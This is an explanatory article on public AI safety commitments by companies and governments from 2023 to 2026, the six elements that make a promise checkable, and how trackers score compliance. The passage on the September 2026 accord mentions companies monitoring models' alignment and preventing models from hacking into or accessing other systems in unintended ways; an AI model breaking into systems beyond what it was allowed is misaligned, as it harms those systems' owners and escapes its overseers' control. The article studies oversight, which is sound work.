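# AI safety commitments and verifiable follow-through: which promises could be checked, which were revised, and how the rest could be verified

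## The promises and the ways of checking them

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to do, or not do, things that affect the safety of artificial intelligence. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test those systems for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the systems against theft and, in the extreme case, not build a system at all. Nearly all of these promises were voluntary when the companies made them. Follow-through, meaning what a company did after the announcement, is often hard to establish because, while some promises result in a public document, others concern events inside a company that outsiders cannot see.

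### Frontier models and the documents around them

Most of the promises concern frontier models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the pledges that sixteen companies made in Seoul, defines these in the usual way, as general-purpose AI models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best in existence. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now. In the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models instead covered only those more capable than the company's own best existing model.

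A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. The central idea is the threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add protections before release, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy). If the protections are not good enough, the company must stop.

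Companies also publish system cards, which some call model cards. A system card is released with a model and gives the company's account of its testing, capabilities and safeguards, whereas a framework sets out what the company will do with future models. The practice comes partly from the sixth White House commitment, to publish a report for every significant new release within scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

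Both documents come from the company itself. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test the company's models or review its claims about risk. Some are non-profits, such as METR in the United States. Others are state bodies, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, which was launched in November 2023 and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, from February 2024, said that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations were not meant to certify a system as "safe", because nobody knew whether the available techniques could support such a verdict.

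### Six sets of promises

| Date | Promise | Who made it | What they promised | Checker or penalty named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | Eight things, among them testing before release, security for model weights and public reports on new models | Neither |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | To collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release | Governments take part in the testing; no penalty |
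| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies, then four more in February 2025 | To publish a safety framework by the next summit, and to hold back any model whose severe risks they cannot keep below their thresholds | Neither |
| February 2025 | G7 Hiroshima Process reporting scheme | Companies that choose to take part | To answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks | The OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers; no penalty |
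| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Thirteen Indian and foreign developers | To improve understanding of how people use AI, and to evaluate models across languages and contexts | None reported |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of control and audit over frontier models | An independent outside auditor or evaluator for each company; no penalty |

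The fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the first seven White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a more mixed group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) added Apple, bringing the number to sixteen. Some of their eight commitments are easier to check than others. An outsider can look for a published report or a bounty for finding flaws, but an AI company would find it quite hard to break the eighth commitment, which is to build AI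 that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The Bletchley summit produced two documents. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The promise about testing is in a separate statement by a smaller group that did not include China. Accounts differ on how firm that promise was. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance of" working together on tests. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government (2023) reported that they had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, called it a landmark agreement in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety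 Summit* (2023). A day later, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that nobody had made clear which models would be tested, or when.

The Seoul signatories committed to producing something specific by the summit in France in February 2025. They also made the most demanding promise in the table, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025).

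The Hiroshima scheme grew out of G7 talks that began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Its common questions make companies easier to compare, although each company writes its own answers.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the New Delhi pledges as a way to support policy on matters such as jobs and to evaluate AI in many languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). These aims are useful, but neither is about catastrophic risk, which had been the main subject at Bletchley and Seoul. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the governments' own declaration, which 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed, contained no concrete commitments.

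The September 2026 accord returned to severe risks, this time as a matter of company governance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is the only entry in the table that requires each company to have its own outside checker. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

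### Why governments settled for voluntary promises

Governments sought voluntary commitments partly because companies could make them faster than legislatures could pass laws. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and it reported that all seven did so before the summit opened. The Biden administration likewise presented the commitments it obtained as something the companies would undertake immediately, and as a "bridge to government action" while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation.

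The other reason was uncertainty about what to require. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He proposed building up the state's ability to test models first, and said companies should not go on "marking their own homework". In its February 2024 paper, the government likewise argued that voluntary measures would let it "test and learn" before it fixed any rules. This argument was reasonable when the tests themselves were new, because a law written in 2023 might well have locked in the wrong ones.

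But this is an argument for delaying binding rules, and the governments that made it expected such rules to come eventually. In the same paper, the UK government anticipated that every country would in time want them for the most capable systems. It warned that intense competition might pull commercial incentives away from the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern as more firms built such systems. The White House signatories intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

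PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the government gets access 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. By the time of the September accord, self-regulation had become US policy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text allows that laws might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited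 the companies with "accepting responsibility".

Companies have their own reasons to sign. One is to influence later regulation, whose subject matter the 2023 commitments might guide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. Another is that promises may make regulation look less urgent. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* makes that point and adds that some companies were already doing what they had just promised, so signing required little of them. A third reason is to be included in the discussions. Executives of medium-sized technology companies complained to Axios that they had no way to take part at Bletchley because the invitations went to the companies with the largest models. These reasons don't prove bad faith. A company that wants to be careful, and fears losing ground to a careless rival, has good reason to want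 the rival to sign too.

Signing a commitment also carries some legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can pursue companies for deceptive statements. According to *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, the commission considers implied as well as express claims and judges the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is a weak defence. The commission has brought hundreds of deception cases over privacy policies, most of which were settled. California has since gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

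Some supporters of the promises never thought they were enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The magazine also asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

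### Four outcomes

A commitment is checkable if someone outside the company could tell from obtainable evidence whether the company kept it. After a company announces a commitment, there are four possible outcomes.

- Kept: the evidence shows that the company did what it promised. The seven companies that published their safety policies before Bletchley did what the British government had asked of them, and anyone could read the result.
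- Shown to be broken: the promise fell due, and the evidence shows that the company did not do it. A company that signed in Seoul and had no framework out when the French summit opened would be a plain case.
- Revised before it applied: the company changed the promise before the situation it covered arose. A company might raise the threshold for a halt, for instance, while its models were still well short of the old one.
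- Impossible to check from outside: the evidence exists, if at all, only inside the company. The White House signatories promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, and an outsider has no view of who has access.

It is not always clear whether a company has broken a promise. In April 2024 Politico reported, according to Computer Weekly, that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to pre-release testing had yet to give the UK institute that access. Under Sunak's version of the agreement, any of them that had released a new model in the meantime appears to have broken its promise. But the participants' own statement set no date and named no models, so under its wording it is hard to say that anything was due yet. The safest description is a reported shortfall, because the promise was too loose to establish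 whether it was broken.

The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain any changes in public updates. A company can therefore revise its framework without breaking its commitments if it publicly explains why. The new version may be much weaker, and critics can fairly object to that, but their complaint is then about the quality of the new promise. Revising the framework without an explanation breaks the commitment to explain changes, even if the changed rule had never applied to any model.

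A promise that nobody can check should not be counted as kept or broken, because there is no evidence either way. Some of the secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of a company's security would help a thief. The Seoul signatories allowed themselves to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial matters to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also said they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments, so a government may be able to check what the public cannot. A single pledge may also be only partly checkable. For example, outsiders may be able to confirm that a company published its framework on time, but not whether its staff follow it.

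## What makes a commitment checkable

The wording of a company's promise largely determines whether outsiders can check it. Consider an invented example: "Before Company A offers any new model to the public, it will have an outside laboratory test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Company A will publish the laboratory's full report on the day of release, unless a court forbids it." The promise specifies six things: who acts (Company A), what they do (have a laboratory run a test), to which models (every new one offered to the public), by when (before release), what evidence will be public (the report) and what exceptions apply (a court order). Anyone with an internet connection could find out whether Company A had kept its word. If any one of the six were missing, that would be difficult or impossible.

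### The six elements

If a promise doesn't name who must keep it, nobody can break it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement that the Dutch government published in November, includes the line that "we all have a role" in protecting society, followed by a "collective responsibility" to protect citizens, businesses and institutions. Those sentences don't assign the work to any particular government or company, so if the protection fails, an outsider can't identify which of them fell short.

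A commitment can make clear who will act without specifying what they will do. Under the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. That wording could cover steps as different as hiring one more person and letting the team block a release.

The choice of models affects which companies a commitment binds. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House changed which models were covered between its first two rounds of signatures. In July 2023 the commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company behind its rivals could have released many models without the commitments applying to any of them. The September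 version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best. Neither version included a way to measure "overall more powerful", so it was unclear whether a model that was better at programming but worse at everything else would be covered.

A promise without a date can always be kept later. The Bletchley statement on testing set no date, so nobody could say that access to a particular model was overdue. A promise about something that may never happen can't have a calendar date, so it needs a trigger that outsiders can recognize when it occurs.

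Evidence is the element that companies most often left out in 2023. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. A company could have fulfilled the other seven without publishing any evidence.

If a commitment states no exceptions, outsiders can reasonably hold the company to every word, although the company may later argue that everyone understood there were limits. An open-ended exception makes the commitment harder to check, because almost any departure from the promise might fall under it.

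### Two Seoul clauses and the 2026 accord

The table applies the six elements to two promises from Seoul and to the accord of September 2026.

| Element | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Seoul: hold back a model that is too dangerous | 2026 accord: four layers of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each of six companies, with an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee |
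| What they do | Publish a framework "focused on severe risks" | Not "develop or deploy" the model | Monitor models, check the monitoring internally, have an outsider check it again, report to the board committee |
| Which models | Frontier models, which the text defines | Frontier models whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds | "Frontier models", with no definition reported |
| By when | The summit in France, February 2025 | No date; the trigger is the company's own finding about risk | No date reported |
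| Public evidence | The framework itself | Only a general promise to be transparent | None reported |
| Exceptions | None to the deadline | None to the halt, but companies may change their approach and withhold sensitive evidence | None reported |

The promise to publish a framework comes close to the invented example. The Seoul text, in AGORA's archived copy, has two provisions that loosen the companies' duties, but neither affects the deadline. One allows their approaches to evolve, but it covers the approaches in the eight numbered paragraphs, and the deadline is in the introduction. The other lets them withhold sensitive information about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. A company could use it to leave detail out of its framework, but it wouldn't excuse failing to publish one.

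Outsiders can also check some of a framework's contents. The signatories agreed to set thresholds and, according to the text, "should" explain how they arrived at them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Any reader can see whether a framework includes thresholds, but it is harder to judge whether they are sensible, and experts may disagree.

The signatories promised to develop their models responsibly and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. But a framework is mostly a plan, so publishing one is weak evidence that a company has developed its models responsibly. A company could publish an excellent framework on time and then ignore it, and the framework, which is the only evidence with a deadline, would look the same.

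The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much stronger in substance but much harder to check, because no one outside the company has to decide anything. The company sets the threshold, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", runs the tests and chooses the protections. Its procedures must then allow it to go ahead only if the company itself "assess[es]" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The duty to halt applies if protections "cannot be applied", so a company that expects to have good enough protections in a year could argue that it is free to continue training in the meantime.

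A note at the end of the text nearly fixes this by requiring that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. The wording could mean the company's own staff, in which case it adds little, or an informed outsider, in which case a framework with thresholds that only insiders can apply falls short of the commitments.

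The signatories also did not have to use the same thresholds, and Tech Monitor reported that they had not agreed on a common and precise definition. Two companies could therefore find the same dangerous ability in their models and both keep their promise, even if one stopped and the other carried on. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told Computer Weekly that international agreement on such "red lines" was vital. Shared thresholds would help an outsider compare companies, but the outsider would still need the test results.

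A promise not to deploy a dangerous model is easier to check than a promise not to develop one, because deployment is public and development is private. If a company releases a model whose system card shows a risk above the company's own threshold, anyone can see the breach. But if a company found halfway through training that a model was too dangerous and abandoned it, as it promised in Seoul, outsiders couldn't credit it with keeping the promise unless it disclosed the decision.

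The September 2026 accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is more about organisation than outcomes. The "super intelligence" in its better-known name doesn't indicate which models it covers, because the phrase is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents. Going by that account, an outsider could check some of the four layers much more fully than others.

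The layer of internal controls has two parts. First, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats. Outsiders cannot see this monitoring. Second, companies ensure that their models do not hack into systems, or access them, "in unintended ways". This is a promise about a result, and it is demanding because a single intrusion would appear to break it. Outsiders can partly check it, because the victim of an intrusion may notice and complain.

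The internal team that checks these controls must be "empowered". A company could show that the team exists by publishing its name and its place in the organisation. The team's power only becomes visible when it tells executives something they don't want to hear. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails. Without a leak like that, an outsider would probably not have known whether anyone at the company had objected.

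If a company names its external auditor or evaluator, an outsider could check that it has one, and could then ask who pays the auditor and what else the auditor sells to the company. Even if the auditor is independent, it assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" by the company, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. An audit could find that a company was not following its own procedures, but it need not reveal whether those procedures are adequate.

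The board committee is probably the easiest layer of oversight to confirm from public documents, since publicly traded companies generally publish who sits on their board committees, but what the committee reads and how it responds would stay private.

The accord's four layers together were meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Yet neither Webindia123 nor Duball mentions a public report or a deadline for companies to have an auditor in place. If there is no deadline, it would be hard to show that a signatory without an auditor in December 2026 had broken its commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but holds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. That seems fair, because the accord has a better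 list of who should check than any earlier promise in this series but very little about how anyone else would learn what they found.

### Vague terms, hidden evidence and exceptions

An outsider who could read every file a company has could check some of its promises within an hour, but the files wouldn't help at all with others.

Access to a company's files wouldn't help where the terms of a commitment are vague. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text. For example, signatories must assess risks before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". If the files showed no tests during training, the company could reply that it had not thought them appropriate, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong. The White House promise to report on "significant" new releases has the same problem, because a company can always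 describe a release as a minor update.

Companies still make commitments that are hard to check. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those who signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes ten principles for "responsible development" and a "human-centred approach". Those phrases describe an attitude, and they would need much more detail before an outsider could find a company in breach of them.

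When the evidence is hidden, a company's internal records would show whether it kept its promise, but outsiders cannot read them. For example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling much more capable AI. The number is precise, but only OpenAI could measure it. The White House promise to restrict access to model weights has a similar problem. More exact wording would not help outsiders check either promise, because they would still need the company to disclose the evidence or an inspector to examine it.

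Sometimes the rules themselves are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026. The government may be able to check whether the companies follow it. Outsiders have neither the evidence to do so nor the text of the framework, so they can't tell which of the six elements it contains.

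Exception clauses cause a different problem. Even if the files clearly show that the company didn't do what it promised, the company could answer that an exception applied. The result then depends on who judges that claim. The Seoul exception for commercial secrets, for example, requires someone to weigh the secret against the benefit to society. The commitment doesn't specify who, so the company that wants to keep the secret decides. A home government that received the information privately would have no stated power to rule that the public should have received it too.

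A commitment is also harder to check when a company can use an exception without announcing it. The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes in their approach, but they don't have to disclose that they are withholding something. If a company's framework doesn't mention insider threats, a reader can't tell whether the company left the subject out because it was sensitive or because it had done no work on it.

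Some exceptions are easy for outsiders to judge. In the invented promise, Company A could stay silent if a court forbade publication, and court orders generally leave a record. Several companies' frameworks have allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a riskier model. Outsiders can only partly check this exception, because the rival's release is public but the company compares the risks itself. Companies that keep such exceptions should at least announce each use and give their reasons. It would be better still to have someone with no stake in the outcome decide whether the exception applies.

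### The argument over vague wording

Loose wording can reasonably be defended on the grounds that so little is known. The Seoul signatories cited the "evolving state of the science" as the reason their approaches might change. If nobody can yet measure how much a model helps someone trying to build a bomb, a precise threshold is a guess, and a company that commits to it may end up stopping a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one.

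The July 2023 White House text shows how quickly specific wording can become outdated. Its test for which models were covered named examples such as GPT-4 and DALL-E 2. If that list was a fixed benchmark, the test would soon have covered many unremarkable models. If the list only illustrated the frontier at the time, it stopped being relevant once better models appeared. The White House replaced the test less than two months later.

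Wang and colleagues criticize the commitments but grant that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same aim, pursue goals other than keeping their legal risk low, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. Very exact wording would reduce some of these advantages. It might also lead companies to promise less, because their lawyers will want to be sure of meeting any stated deadlines and numbers.

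The science needed to check some commitments was also still incomplete in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's published blueprint for federal AI rules, argues that the blueprint looks like a list of obligations but is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. It says that evaluations of severe risks, third-party audits and transparency reports that readers can compare all depend on earlier steps. On this view, requiring a company to pass an audit achieves little until somebody has worked out what the audit consists of.

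A vague aim can still come with precise duties to disclose. A company may not know what level of biological knowledge makes a model dangerous, but it knows which tests it ran, when, who ran them and what the results were, and it can promise to publish a list. The Seoul text already includes one such duty, which requires signatories to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders in judging whether they follow their own frameworks. The words "if at all" make the underlying aim very weak, because a company may involve nobody. But the company must then say so, and a reader can check whether it has.

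The first of Wang and colleagues' three recommendations is that a commitment should specify both its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. The White House commitments did neither well, so the researchers had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions of their own to score them.

They also want commitments to fit the companies that sign them. The White House asked every signatory to protect its model weights, including some that largely do not develop models. When such a company reports nothing, an outsider can't easily tell whether it neglected the commitment or the commitment didn't apply. The 2026 accord raises the same problem by giving Nvidia, whose main business is chips, the same four layers as OpenAI.

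Their remaining recommendation is public verification. Six months after signing, for instance, companies might publish a report listing what they did about each commitment. Ideally the report would also show whether they changed anything, since a company can keep a promise by continuing to do what it did before. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is justified, but they think companies could probably publish more than they do without harming their finances, reputation or security.

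This reply is convincing for some of the six elements and weaker for others. Immature science is a good reason to make a threshold provisional, and sometimes to leave the choice of test open. It has no bearing on who will act, by what date, or whether they will tell anyone. Disclosure also has limits. A company's report on its own tests is still the company's account, and if companies use different tests, readers may learn what each one did without learning whose models are safer.

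The accord's promise of an external auditor could be made much easier to check without any new science. A firmer version might commit each signatory to name its auditor by the end of March 2027, list the models the audit covers, and publish the auditor's conclusions within a month of receiving them. The company could remove passages that would help an attacker, provided the auditor publicly confirmed that each cut was necessary. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as a good control, and the science for that may not be ready, but by April 2027 anyone could see which of the six companies had an auditor.

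## How trackers turn promises into scores

Trackers are outside projects that try to record or score whether companies have kept their commitments, even loosely worded ones. Some give each company a single percentage or letter grade, which is easy to quote and compare. To produce that score, the people running the tracker have to decide what counts as one promise, what counts as evidence, what to do when a company discloses nothing, and how to combine the results. Some of these choices change a company's rank or turn a fail into a pass.

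### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the eight White House commitments with thirty yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators, with wording taken from the White House text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, has three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

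The researchers then looked for evidence on each of the sixteen signatories. They accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, technical reports and blog posts. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company's score depended only on what it chose to publish. After reading each company's main documents, they used an AI search tool to look for more and personally checked the sources it returned.

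They also wrote a test for every indicator. To earn the mark for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Salesforce reported nineteen internal rounds of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, but got no mark for them because it gave no evidence that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

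Two of the four researchers independently answered all 480 questions (thirty for each of sixteen companies). They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. But roughly half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed on about 240. The scorers therefore got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments, which seems right. They released every final score with its justification, so a reader who disagrees can rescore a company.

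OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 marks, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six were the only signatories in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Apple scored lowest, with four marks, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45. The earlier group had slightly more time to publish, but the later group still had more than fifteen months, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the earlier signatories' businesses better.

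Some marks were easy to get. Every company earned one for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway, and another for joining a forum for sharing information, because all sixteen belonged to the same US government consortium. The researchers also did not deduct marks for conduct that worked against a promise. Meta got its mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could therefore earn a mark by showing a step in the promised direction, without keeping the promise overall.

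### Why the average is 52, 53 or 54 percent

Different versions of the study by Wang and colleagues give different averages for the sixteen companies. The results table in a full-length version adds up to 251 passes out of 480, or 52.3 percent. The results section of the conference paper gives 53.3 percent, which works out to 256 passes.

The published figures account for all five extra passes. Three went to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The researchers passed it by default on all three indicators for model weight security because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. The other two were for information sharing between companies, where the number of companies with a mark rose from seven to nine.

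The 54 percent figure in the conference paper's abstract matches neither total and is probably a slip. The abstracts on Wang and colleagues' proceedings page and in their listing for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still have 52 percent. The best figure is 53 percent, because it treats Palantir the way the study treats other companies to which a promise did not apply.

Palantir also affects the study's most striking result, the low scores for model weight security. The usual figures, an average of 17 percent with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero, count Palantir as a failure. If it passes by default, the average is 23 percent and ten companies score zero. The conference paper mixes the two, giving 17 percent in its abstract, 22.9 percent in its results and eleven zeros in both places. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment either way. Leaving Palantir aside, the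 researchers awarded only eight marks for it: two each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one each to Amazon and Google. Anthropic was the only company that disclosed a programme for insider threats.

Default passes had a much larger effect on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images, which had the highest average score, at 92 percent. Half of the signatories made no models that produce audio or images, so they passed all four of the promise's indicators without doing anything. Including Palantir's three, companies received 35 passes on promises that didn't apply to them. Excluding those, 221 of the remaining 445 results were passes, or just under 50 percent.

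The scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than three times the weight of rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, with two. The table in the full-length version also gives scores with each of the eight commitments counted equally instead. The average drops to 48 percent, and Microsoft, at 74, moves ahead of Google, at 72. Neither weighting is obviously right, since the White House didn't rank its commitments, so a gap of a few points between two companies means very little if changing the weighting can reverse it.

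### When a company discloses nothing

A score of zero in this study can mean that a company's documents did not meet the test or that the researchers found no relevant documents. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

Suppose a company's documents show that it met five of a tracker's ten indicators and failed one, and the company discloses nothing about the other four. If the tracker counts silence as failure, the company scores 50 percent. But it might have met any number of the four undisclosed indicators, so the true score is between 50 and 90 percent. In general, if a company demonstrably met *m* of *n* indicators and disclosed nothing about *u* of them, the true score is between *m/n* and (*m* + *u*)/*n*.

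Leaving out the four indicators on which the company is silent would give 5/6, or 83 percent, but that would reward companies for hiding their failures. Counting them as failures can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose a rival discloses everything and is found to have met six indicators and failed four. It scores 60 percent and ranks above the silent company, which may have kept as many as nine of its ten promises.

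On weight security, the researchers explained all three zeros for Scale AI and Stability AI by noting that they had found no relevant evidence. Those companies may have had poor security, or good security that they didn't describe. The 17 percent average is therefore a minimum, and outsiders can't tell how much higher the true figure is.

Wang and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which supports their view that others could safely disclose more. The rule gives companies a reason to publish, because that is the only way to raise their scores.

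The objection to counting silence as failure is that, except under the commitment on public reporting, it penalizes companies for not disclosing what they never agreed to disclose. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government or another company.

The objection is right about what the scores mean, but there is still a case for using them to encourage disclosure. OpenAI's 83 percent score means that it had published adequate evidence on 83 percent of the indicators, apart from any default passes, not that it broke the other 17 percent of its promises. A tracker could keep the incentive and avoid the confusion by printing both ends of the range, and the released justifications would let someone do this for the White House scores.

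Scoring a lack of disclosure as failure is much easier to justify for the promise to publish reports on new models, because a company that doesn't publish a report has broken that promise. Companies averaged 64 percent on the seven indicators for this promise. A zero could still be a mistake, since the researchers may have overlooked a document. They complain that companies often take pages down or bury them deep in their websites.

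### Letter grades from a panel

The *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses expert judgement instead of a yes-or-no test. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

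The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents but, unlike Wang and colleagues, also used journalism, results from outside safety tests and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The reviewers had no fixed weights to follow, so one could treat a company's record on whistleblowers as decisive for governance while another emphasized its legal structure more. They were supposed to grade against an absolute standard, so every company could fail.

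To calculate the overall score, the institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The table shows the published grades, with the official score beside the average of the six published letters converted to numbers.

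| Company | Overall | Official score | Average of letters | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
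| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
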